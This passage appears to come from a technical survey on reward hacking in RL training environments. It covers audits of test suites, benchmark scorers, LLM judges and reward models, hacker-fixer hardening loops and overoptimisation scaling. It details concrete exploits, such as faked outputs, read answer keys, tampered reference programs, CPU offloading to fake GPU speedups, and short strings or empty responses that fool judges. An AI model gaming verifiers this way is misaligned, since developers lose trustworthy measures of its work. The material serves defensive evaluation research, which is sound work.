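The number of attempts matters because a rate per attempt differs from a rate per task. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 43.5% of its attempts and, with three attempts per task, exploited 68.6% of the tasks. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, it would have exploited about 82% of them, so its successes were concentrated in the weaker tasks.

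Three failed attempts are poor evidence that a task is safe. Even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, all three would fail one time in twenty. Rare exploits also matter because training samples many outputs. Three attempts would almost certainly miss an exploit that works once in 1,000 tries, but a training run that samples 64 outputs for each of 1,000 such tasks would reward it about 64 times.

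Each rewarded output also has to be checked, because an attacker sometimes earns the reward by doing the task rather than by using an exploit. Zeng and colleagues used a language-model judge for this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) needs no judge because it plants two kinds of exploit in 89 terminal tasks, a hidden solution and readable tests, and automatically records whether an agent uses them. This measures how readily an agent uses an available exploit, but not how many other exploits a verifier has, because it records only the planted ones.

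### Wrong patches that pass real test suites

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) attacked the test suites of software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass a task's tests while leaving the program wrong. It had up to three rounds, and after the first it used the logs of its failed attempts. Rajan applied each patch inside the task's container, an isolated copy of the software the task needs, and ran the project's own tests. A task counted as hackable if at least one of these patches passed.

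On SWE-bench Verified, 14 of 49 tasks were hackable, which is the 28.5% quoted earlier. The attacker found nine in the first round and five more in the two later rounds, so a single attempt would have missed more than a third. The model calls cost $6.04. Rajan also made one attempt on each of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of 4,578 software tasks. Sixteen attempts gave a usable result, and in four of those the verifier accepted a wrong patch.

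These samples are small, so the 95% intervals for the true rate are wide: about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and about 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The intervals are valid only if the tasks were sampled randomly, but all 49 SWE-bench tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

Running the tests confirms that a patch passes but not that it is wrong. The audit's main evidence that a patch is wrong is the instruction given to the model. The audit may therefore overcount exploits, since a program that looks like a false positive sometimes turns out to be acceptable, as with the MBPP programs described earlier. It may also undercount them, because a stronger attacker with more attempts would probably have found exploits in more tasks. The sizes of both errors are unknown.

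Rajan combines several measurements into an environment quality score for each task:

$$\text{EQS} = 0.35\,V + 0.30\,(1-H) + 0.20\,F_1 + 0.15\,D$$

$V$ measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and $H$ is the share of attack patches that pass. $F_1$ measures how closely a language-model judge agrees with the test results, and $D$ uses other models' success rates to estimate how much a policy could learn from the task. Rajan keeps tasks that score above 0.70, repairs those between 0.40 and 0.70, and drops the rest.

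Of the 50 tasks scored, 38 were marked to keep, 11 to repair and one to drop. Since 14 were hackable and only 12 were marked for repair or removal, at least two tasks with a known exploit must have been marked to keep. This can happen because the score is a weighted sum, so good values on other measures can offset a successful attack. Rajan chose the weights by judgement and describes the thresholds as a policy choice. For training, it seems safer to treat any confirmed exploit as a reason for repair, whatever the rest of the score.

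Rajan then looked for signs that real models benefit from the weak tests. For each of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Rajan compared the pass rate on the 14 hackable tasks with the rate on the other 35. Submissions passed the hackable tasks more often than other tasks that human developers had rated as equally difficult, by an average of 14.1 percentage points (95% interval 11.8 to 16.5). The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

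That interval is too narrow, because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 hackable tasks happen to be easier for some unrelated reason, nearly every submission will show a difference. For a submission that solves half the tasks, the difference between 14 tasks and 35 has a standard error of about 16 points. The reported interval implies a standard error of 1.2 points, close to the 1.4 we get by dividing 16 by $\sqrt{134}$, which is valid only if each submission faced its own sample of tasks. The correct interval is much wider and could easily include zero.

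Difficulty clearly explains part of the effect, since the difference was 25.6 points before Rajan adjusted for difficulty, and the human ratings used may not capture all of it. The comparison also uses only pass rates and does not check whether the submitted patches were wrong, so it is consistent with weak tests inflating scores but can't establish by how much. As further support, Rajan cites OpenAI's announcement in February 2026 that 59.4% of the problems it audited had flawed tests. However, those tests rejected correct solutions rather than accepting wrong ones.

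### An audit of 1,860 terminal tasks

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search of this kind in *Terminal Wrench*, covering 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They first added an instruction to each task to look for shortcuts, ran more than 40,000 attempts, and found at least one apparent exploit in 395 tasks. They then attacked those tasks again with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and confirmed exploits in 331, or 18% of the original 1,860.

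The results of the second stage show why confirmation matters.

| Attacker | Attempts | Earned the reward | Confirmed as exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 87% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 70% | 61% |

Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of confirmed exploits, although it would appear to be the strongest attacker if judged by reward alone. Its rate was low because it often solved the task properly, despite the instruction to find a shortcut. An attack success rate therefore reflects a model's tendency to cheat as well as its ability.

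Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report an audit with the same tasks, the same three attackers and the same total of 3,632 exploit attempts. They count 409 exploitable environments, or 22%. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives a third count, 323, for the same number of attempts. The three counts evidently come from the same data, so they should not be added together.

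Nearly all the difference between 331 and 409 comes from the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks. The count for SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, hardly changes, from 241 to 238, while the count for the other benchmarks rises from 90 to 171. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, it rises from 14 of 89 tasks to 47. A looser standard in the second stage cannot fully explain the difference, because only 395 tasks entered that stage, fewer than 409. The count of 409 must include some tasks from outside that group or define an environment differently. Until the reason is clear, 331 is the safer figure for the whole audit, because it refers to a published list of tasks with their exploits. Both counts leave out exploits that the three attackers failed to find.

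Zeng and colleagues checked the judge by hand on the first 49 environments with a reported exploit and found no mistakes. If those environments were typical, the share of mistaken reports is probably below 6%. The check does not cover exploits that the judge mistook for honest solutions.

Judges catch fewer exploits when they cannot read the attacker's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each attempt looked, using a threshold that flagged 5% of honest solutions. The model caught 82% of the exploits when it could see the attacker's reasoning, but only 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. A language model also helped label the exploits, so these figures partly measure how far two automated judges agree.

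Most of the exploits left the verifier intact. In 2,243 of the 3,632, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. One agent, for example, wrote a disk-monitoring script that ignored the diagnostic data and based its health reports on the disks' names. In 1,071 cases, agents fabricated the expected output. They read the verifier's code or answer key in 529 cases and replaced system programs or libraries in 428. (An attempt can belong to several categories.) Separating the agent from the verifier would help against the last two categories, but stopping solutions with no real logic requires better tests.

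Many tasks also had more than one fault. In one, the agent was supposed to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. The attackers variously faked the software packages, the running process and the program that reports the resolutions. An attacker that stopped after its first success would have missed the other two exploits.

### Attackers that read the benchmark's code

The terminal attackers worked from the outside, one task at a time, but an attacker with the benchmark's code can look for faults in the scoring system shared by all the tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks this way. It first maps how the benchmark runs and scores a submission, noting each point where the evaluator handles something controlled by the agent being tested. It then scans for known kinds of flaw, partly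 with conventional code-analysis tools. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and revises it to raise the score on as many tasks as possible.

The scan uses eight classes of flaw, which the researchers derived from past incidents.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
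| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs or parses material that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in the output manipulates a language-model judge |
| Weak string matching | Keywords or loose patterns earn credit |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The evaluator relies on results that the agent can alter |
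| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task does not require |

BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks. It produced working exploits for all ten and near-perfect scores on nine, without solving any tasks. These results are compatible with the much lower 18% to 22% in the terminal audit, because one flaw in shared scoring code can expose every task in a benchmark, whereas the terminal exploits were specific to individual tasks. A developer has to look for both kinds of flaw, because a sound scoring system can still run a weak test.

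Wang and colleagues required each exploit to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions a model has during a normal run. A policy could therefore carry out these exploits, though it would have to find them without first reading the evaluator's code. At least one model, IQuest-Coder-V1, did find such a flaw. It reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but for about a quarter of its correct answers it copied the fix from the project's history.

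Models also vary in how often they use an available exploit. Gupta and Joshi report rates from 0% to 22.3% for 13 frontier models on script-based graders. These rates appear to come from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures this behaviour in agents that use tools. A developer who tested such graders only with a model at 0% would have found nothing wrong with them. Hardening the graders reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks.

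### Searching a judge's own likely outputs

An attacker can search for text that changes a language-model judge's verdicts, even though the judge has no code to inspect for bugs. Zhao's team tried ten strings chosen by hand. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search by using the judge model itself to suggest strings.

A judge that answers yes or no gives each word a score, and the higher score decides the verdict. The difference is

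$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

so the judge accepts an output when $F$ is negative. For each of 50 questions, Li and colleagues asked the judge model to begin a solution and followed its most probable continuations. The search kept 300 candidates of one token and gradually narrowed to five candidates of seven tokens. Each candidate then replaced the whole response in the judge's normal prompt, and the search kept those that turned a rejection into an acceptance.

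Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the prompts that the judge had originally rejected correctly had at least one discovered string that fooled it. This figure depends heavily on the number of strings tried. On MATH, for example, they tried 936 strings against Llama-3.3-70B, compared with ten in the hand-picked set. If each of 936 strings independently fooled a judge on only one prompt in 200, at least one would succeed on 99% of prompts. The median string worked on 30.3% of prompts, which is a better guide to what a policy would gain from finding one.

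The false-positive rate also depends on whether the string replaces the solution or is added to it. When Li and colleagues added the strings to an incorrect solution, average false-positive rates were 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, and 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. They were at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for the judge that Zhao's team had retrained. For a policy that still writes full solutions, the rate would be closer to these lower figures.

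Some judges are vulnerable to ordinary text. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained formatting marks, references to the answer or words for a verdict. Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so cleaning the input would prevent most of its false positives. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, and a common one-word opening was enough for it to accept the response on 85% of the MATH prompts.

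The search on Omni-Judge also shows how easy it is to overcount exploits. The strings in these tests came from other models. When Li and colleagues instead searched Omni-Judge's own likely outputs, they found 526 that it accepted, but 491 of them contained the correct answer. The other 35 were false positives, and each worked on only one question.

### Gibberish that reward models prefer

Reward models give a graded score, so an attacker can gradually improve an output even if no early attempt succeeds. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack a reward model in this way. The attacker saw only the scores, not the reward model's weights or gradients.

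To take the search beyond ordinary language, they put a fixed scrambler between the attacker and the reward model. A language model represents text as numbered tokens. One version of the scrambler used a random table to replace each of the attacker's tokens with another. A second version interpreted the attacker's token numbers using the reward model's vocabulary, which also turned sentences into nonsense. GRPO then trained the attacker on the reward model's scores for the scrambled text, with no KL penalty.

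The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a standard benchmark for reward models. An attack counted as successful if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Average score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | not applicable |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker, random table | +43.78 | 100% |
| Attacker, second vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |

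The low score for random tokens means that the reward model does not overrate all unfamiliar text. The scrambled text also scored badly before training, averaging −18.15 and beating GPT-5's answer only 1.1% of the time, so the attacker had to learn which nonsense text would score well. Attacks on a second reward model, based on Qwen, succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

In the second-vocabulary attack, the score depended unexpectedly on response length. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about +7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, but the full 2,048 tokens scored more than +30. A test that cut responses short to save computation would have missed the exploit.

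### Whether a policy would find the same exploits

An attack proves that an exploit exists, but not that a policy will produce it often enough to matter. For text, a rough guide is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a string is under a language model. If a string has a perplexity of 10, its tokens had a typical probability of one in ten. The probability of sampling the whole string is

$$P = \text{perplexity}^{-\text{length}}$$

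A policy would sample a two-token string with a perplexity of 10 once in 100 attempts, and a seven-token string with the same perplexity once in 10 million, or about once in a training run the size of DeepSeekMath's. The strings that Li and colleagues found have perplexities between 1 and 100. Gradient-based attacks typically produce strings with perplexities of a million or more, and a policy would never sample even a short one.

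Li and colleagues conclude that a policy could plausibly produce their strings. This is convincing for the short strings, but a seven-token string with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of only $10^{-14}$. They also measured perplexity under the model used for the search, which may assign different probabilities from the policy.

Their training experiments allow a more direct comparison. The second column of the table below gives the share of MATH prompts on which at least one string fooled the judge. A run counts as collapsed if the policy produced at least 200 false positives.

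| Judge used as the reward | Fooled by the strings | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | no collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

The search gave the wrong impression of two of the three judges. Omni-Judge was most vulnerable to fragments of chat formatting, which the small policy never discovered. General-Verifier resisted the strings, but when it scored an unfinished solution, it sometimes made up the missing answer and approved it. The strings for both judges came from searches on other models, so a search designed for General-Verifier might have found more effective ones. In a separate check with chat-formatting attacks, General-Verifier accepted 32% of wrong responses on MATH.

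The warning about Qwen3-30B was correct, but the policy mostly used a different exploit. Across the MATH and GSM8K runs, 88% of the 13,190 false positives were empty responses. The search never tried an empty response because it started at one token, but the null-output test described earlier would have included one. The policy was also very small, at 0.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the same judge produced 96 to 191 false positives in each of three runs, too few for a collapse but still a problem.

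The gibberish attack is further from ordinary training because its policy wrote text that was natural to it, and the scrambler produced the nonsense. A normal policy would have to write the nonsense itself, and a KL penalty would discourage 2,048 improbable tokens far more than a one-word opening. Still, the attack shows that a reward model's high benchmark ranking doesn't usefully limit the scores it can give to worthless text. This matters most to developers planning a long run with a weak KL penalty, because graded scores could lead the policy to such text in small steps.

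An attacker that has to stay close to ordinary language should better indicate which exploits a policy will find. Beigi and colleagues trained theirs with a KL penalty for this reason, and they have some evidence that its exploits were relevant. In ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B, 56.9% of responses to coding tasks gamed the tests. This fell to 32.3% when they retrained the reward model on their attacker's outputs, and to 36.4% when they used examples from an attacker that looked for disagreements between reward models. The difference between the two attackers is small, but both found weaknesses that the policy would otherwise have used.

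A verifier's resistance to unnatural strings is weak evidence that it is safe. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that withstood gradient-based attacks but that a policy exploited during training.

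## Repairing a verifier and testing the repair

Once an attacker has found an exploit, the developer can harden the verifier by changing it or its environment so that known exploits fail and correct work still passes. Earlier test results may not apply to the changed verifier. Rerunning only the original exploit won't reveal the two main ways a repair can fail. The exploit may return in a form that the new checks don't cover, or the new checks may reject correct work.

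### Generated tests that reject the correct solution

After finding wrong patches that passed real test suites, Rajan tried to repair 11 of the tasks. A language model wrote new tests meant to catch the known exploits, and a language-model judge read each test and decided whether it would catch them. By the judge's verdicts, 10 of the 11 tasks were repaired.

Rajan then checked eight of the judge's 24 approvals by running the tests. A good test passes on the correct solution and fails on the exploit, and only one of the eight did both. Six failed on the correct solution, and the test runner could not load the remaining one. One of the six was written as if an escape function in Django, a web framework, converts HTML codes into ordinary characters, when it does the opposite. The judge had identified what each test was supposed to check but had missed that the test was broken.

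Rajan therefore ran every new test on the correct solution before showing it to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed (the 61.9% quoted earlier). Once the failing tests were excluded, only 3 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired. When the model could write new tests to replace those that failed, the count rose to 9. A plain instruction to generate more tests also led to 9 repairs, so the wording of the request hardly mattered.

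The figure of nine is still partly the judge's opinion, because the loop ran each test on the correct solution but not on the exploit, although Rajan had the exploit patches and could have tested them too. A test that accepts one correct solution may also still reject others, but running it on that solution does rule out the worst case, in which the verifier gives no reward even to the solution the task was built around.

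### The steps of a hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues introduced a more thorough method in June 2026, in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. It uses three language-model agents: a hacker that attacks the verifier, a fixer that patches it, and a solver that attempts the task legitimately to check that the patched verifier still accepts correct work. Zeng and colleagues published an expanded version in October 2026. It works as follows:

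1. **Isolate the grading.** The system runs a reference solution in a disposable container and uses the files it changes to list what an agent's work should produce. The verifier then runs in a separate container that receives only the listed files. A solver with access to the reference solution confirms that the task is still possible.
2. **Attack.** The hacker reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts to earn the full reward without doing the task.
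3. **Confirm.** A judge decides whether a rewarded attempt was an exploit or a legitimate solution. Only exploits go to the fixer.
4. **Patch.** The fixer sees the exploit and some legitimate solutions. It may change the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files.
5. **Review the patch.** A reviewer blocks patches that remove real checks, hide the tests or demand more numerical precision than the task does.
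6. **Replay.** Every stored legitimate solution must still pass.
7. **Solve afresh.** A solver attempts the task from the original instruction alone. If it passes, its solution joins the stored ones.
8. **Attack again.** The hacker attacks the patched verifier.

If a patch fails a check, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again, while the last accepted version stays in place. The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the hacker can no longer earn the reward.

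The June version was simpler. The agent and the tests shared a container, and the loop accepted a patch if the solver could still pass. But fixers could share their patches through a common pool, which is useful when many tasks share grading code. On KernelBench, the set of GPU programming tasks, the final verifier for one task contained defences from 13 other tasks and none that its own fixer had written.

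### How an exploit comes back

Zeng and colleagues describe a KernelBench task that shows why the loop repeats the attack after each patch. The agent had to write a fast GPU program that averages a large array along one dimension. The verifier checked the program's output and measured its speed.

| What the hacker did | How the fixer responded |
|---|---|
| Overwrote the saved reference outputs with zeros and returned zeros | Accepted only the solution file from the agent |
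| Read the saved reference outputs and returned them | Ran the submission before creating those outputs |
| Modified the reference program while the submission ran | Restricted the submission's permissions |
| Returned correct results when checked and zeros when timed | Checked the output of every timed run |
| Computed the result once and returned a stored copy each time | Used a new input for every run |

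After the fifth patch, three more attacks failed and the loop marked the task as robust. Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit in a separate evaluation. The exploit moved the calculation to the CPU, so the verifier, which timed only the GPU, recorded a large speedup. Each patch had blocked the latest exploit, but none had made the verifier time the whole calculation.

A repair can also create new weaknesses. In one of the June experiments, the hacker could not read the verifier's code, and the resulting patches raised the success rate of published exploits on Terminal Bench from 42.9% to 50.7%. Zhong and colleagues think the patches added shell scripts that the exploits could hijack.

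Some faults can't be fixed by patching the verifier. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. A verifier running inside the container can't distinguish this from an ordinary deletion, so the developer would have to redesign the environment or drop the task.

### Results on Terminal Bench

Zeng and colleagues tested the October loop on the same 102 Terminal Bench tasks they had used to compare attackers. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model in the same family as GPT-5.6-Sol, ran the loop. The three attackers then attacked the isolated and hardened versions under the same conditions as the originals, with no information about what had happened in the loop. They also attempted the tasks legitimately. The table gives success rates per attempt for Opus 5.

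| Version of the tasks | Legitimate solves | Attacks, no help | Attacks, published exploits | Attacks, verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated grading | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation stopped most of the published exploits because all eight tamper with programs the verifier uses, such as the Python interpreter. It made little difference when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, probably because the model could then produce files that satisfied weak checks without touching the grading container. The rate in that setting fell by 36.2 points, and the loop accounted for 33.0 of them. Returns diminished quickly, with 19.3 of those 33.0 points from the first two rounds and 13.7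 from the other thirteen.

The remaining exploits were concentrated in a few tasks. Without help, Opus 5 exploited only 18 of the 102 hardened tasks, but on those it succeeded in more than two-thirds of its attempts. A developer could leave such tasks out of training.

The loop had mixed results on the other benchmarks. On 53 KernelBench tasks, the success rate of unaided attacks by Opus 5 fell from 93.1% to zero, but attacks with access to the verifier's code still succeeded 81.1% of the time. On 155 of the automatically generated SETA tasks, the success rate of unaided attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, but the rate of legitimate solves also fell, from 95.3% to 90.3%. For Gemini, the rate of legitimate solves on SETA fell by 8 points.

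These solve rates count every attempt that earned the reward when the model was asked to do the task properly, and nobody checked whether the solutions were right. A small fall in the rate may therefore mean that the hardened verifier rejects some correct work, or that it no longer accepts wrong work.

### One repair or many

The loop takes more computation than a single repair, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether one repair would be enough. They attacked each isolated task up to 45 times, collected up to 15 successful attacks, and had the fixer write one repair against all of them. The table again gives results for Opus 5.

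| Method | Legitimate solves | Attacks, no help | Attacks, verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single repair with the three checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Single repair without them | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

In their text, Zeng and colleagues compare the loop's 63.1% with the unchecked repair's 72.5%, a 9-point advantage for the loop. The checked repair is a fairer comparison because it uses the same checks as the loop, and against it the loop's advantage is 20 points.

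The loop also used more computation (an estimated $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24), which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the difference. But more attacks can't be the whole explanation, because the loop was already ahead of the checked single repair after two rounds, when the hacker had made at most six attempts per task.

One task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows what a fixed set of attacks can miss. The single repair added new tests, but these relied on a comparison function that a submission could replace with one that did nothing. In the loop, the hacker exploited this weakness in the first patched version, and the fixer then removed the weakness. Given the verifier's code, Opus 5 later succeeded in all three attacks on the single repair and in none of three on the loop's version.

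### Checking that correct work still passes

In the June KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues saved computation by checking each patch only against the reference solution, without a proper solver. The reference solution never used a standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, so patches that blocked the function still passed the check. The final verifier rejected every legitimate solution that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had written.

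Over-strict checks can also make a verifier look more secure than it is. After five rounds, the KernelBench verifier rejected all of Gemini's unaided attacks, but it also rejected all of its legitimate solutions. When Zhong and colleagues later relaxed the two faulty checks in every version, the five-round version accepted 98% of the legitimate solutions and 61% of the attacks. From the eighth round onwards, the relaxed verifier still blocked all the attacks, so the later defences did not depend on the over-strict checks.

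A language-model solver reduces the problem but does not remove it. The June loop used one on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, and Gemini's unaided attack rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but its legitimate solve rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression. The fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference, which caught programs that faked convergence but also rejected legitimate solutions that had changed the objective, for example by adding a penalty on large coefficients.

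The October version added patch review and replay. Zeng and colleagues reran the loop without each check to measure its effect, again with Opus 5 on the 102 tasks.

| Checks used | Legitimate solves | Attacks, verifier's code |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solve | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No patch review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 57.5% |

Dropping all three checks lowered the legitimate solve rate by 20 points, but dropping only replay lowered it by less than 4, and dropping either of the others alone did not lower it. The checks seem to catch many of the same bad patches, so a developer with little compute could start with replay, which only reruns stored solutions. The fresh solve can still find faults that replay misses. In an image-classifier task, one patch passed replay on all 11 stored solutions, but its list of transferred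 files omitted one that a new solution needed. The fresh solve failed, and the fixer restored the file.

Developers can also make new correct solutions by altering a known one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write variants of the reference patches for SWE-bench Verified, and three models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the original. If an equivalent variant failed, the tests were too strict and a model loosened them. If a wrong variant passed, a model wrote a test to reject it.

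Even so, when Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 with new tests that required some detail of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%. But as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, the figure is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject. One over-strict test might reject nearly every alternative solution to a task or hardly any.

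### Whether weaker models can harden verifiers against stronger ones

Both hacker-fixer studies claim that a weaker model can protect a verifier from a stronger one. This would let developers use current models to prepare verifiers for more capable future policies. The weaker model has the advantage of being able to read the verifier's code and attack it repeatedly.

The October results support the claim for present-day models. Attack success fell for all three attackers on all three benchmarks, whether or not they could read the verifier's code. Letting the weaker hacker read the code was important. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from it during the loop, Opus 5's success rate stayed at 91.2% when it could read the code and fell only to 25.8% when it could not.

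But much of the protection against unaided attacks came from isolation, which does not depend on a clever hacker. Isolation alone reduced Opus 5's unaided success rate from 69.9% to 30.1%, the loop alone reduced it to 33.3%, and the two together reduced it to 12.1%.

The June result on KernelBench, where attack success fell to zero, is limited evidence that the repaired verifier would withstand training. Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier on one task and scored the same stored submissions against each version. They argue that attackers with no feedback would have written the same submissions for every version. But a policy in training gets feedback from its rewards, so unlike a fixed set of submissions, it can adapt to the repaired verifier.

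The loop also needs a solver that can do the task, to check that the patched verifier still accepts correct work. Before hardening began, both studies excluded tasks that the solver failed, and the 102 tasks in the October study were also ones that Luna could hack. The method therefore works least well on tasks beyond the weaker model's ability. If those tasks are also hard for the policy, an exploit on one of them would receive an especially large advantage.

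During training, a policy usually sees the task and its working environment but not the verifier's code, so the 12% success rate for unaided attacks is closer to its situation than Opus 5's 63% rate with the code. The unaided attackers were also told to cheat, and an ordinary policy is not, so a policy might start with an even lower rate.

The 63% does show that exploitable flaws remain, on 73 of the 102 tasks, and a policy can find one by chance without reading any code. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, where the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. On two occasions, hackers that could read the code found a way to slow down the reference program, which in one case produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 unaided attempts found this exploit, but the true rate of finding it unaided could still be as high as about 6%.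 Even at a tenth of that rate, about a third of groups of 64 rollouts would include the exploit.

### Whether repaired tests train a better model

Rajan does not claim that repairing tests improves training, and Zeng and colleagues leave the question to future work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arctic-SWE*. They started with 17,861 software repair tasks whose tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. On 5,351 of these, a plausible wrong patch still earned the full reward. They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of those tasks, requiring that the correct patch still pass and that each new check follow from the task description or the software's established behaviour.

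They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. On 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% after 200 steps. The other model never did better than 55.5% in 350 steps.

The repair would have looked harmful if judged by training results alone. By step 250, the model trained with the original tests had fully mastered 40.9% of its tasks, meaning that all eight rollouts in a group passed, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the repaired tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong patches that the original tests accepted. Tests that reject correct patches would also slow apparent mastery, but they would be unlikely to improve the score on other problems.

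The size of the benefit is uncertain because most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use a single training run per setting, and each score, measured on 483 problems, has a standard error of about 2 points. All the training tasks also had tests with a known fault, so strengthening tests would probably help less in a collection where most were already sound.

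## Raising optimisation pressure in steps

A hardened verifier has to withstand more than the attacks that led to its repair. Before a large run, a developer can raise optimisation pressure in steps and compare the nominal reward with a reference verifier's score at each step.

### Ways to raise the pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training favours outputs with high nominal reward. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Increasing n raises the pressure without changing the model. Training applies pressure by updating the model, so the pressure grows with the number of steps. For both methods, KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved from the starting policy's.

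Using a more capable model or a longer task also raises optimisation pressure, though these are easier to forget. A more capable model can produce high-scoring outputs that a weaker one would never find. A longer task leaves more room to satisfy the verifier without doing the task, because one verdict covers more work.

One measurement at low optimisation pressure can miss a serious fault. Suppose a verifier ranks ordinary outputs correctly but gives its top score to a worthless kind of output that the policy writes once in 500 attempts. The worthless output is selected on only about 0.8% of tasks with n = 4, so the verifier looks sound, but it is selected on 86% of tasks with n = 1,000.

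### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Later work builds on the measurements that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as correct by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy corresponds to the verifier under test, and the gold model to a perfect reference.

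With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The falling part is overoptimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting policy follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it erodes. Each method has its own pair of values, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, so it passed a real test of prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

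Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

In an invented example, best-of-n has coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ and peaks at $d = 2$ (4 nats), with a gain of 1.00. Reinforcement learning has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.24$ and peaks at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ (about 20 nats), with a gain of 1.08.

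| KL divergence (nats) | n needed | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
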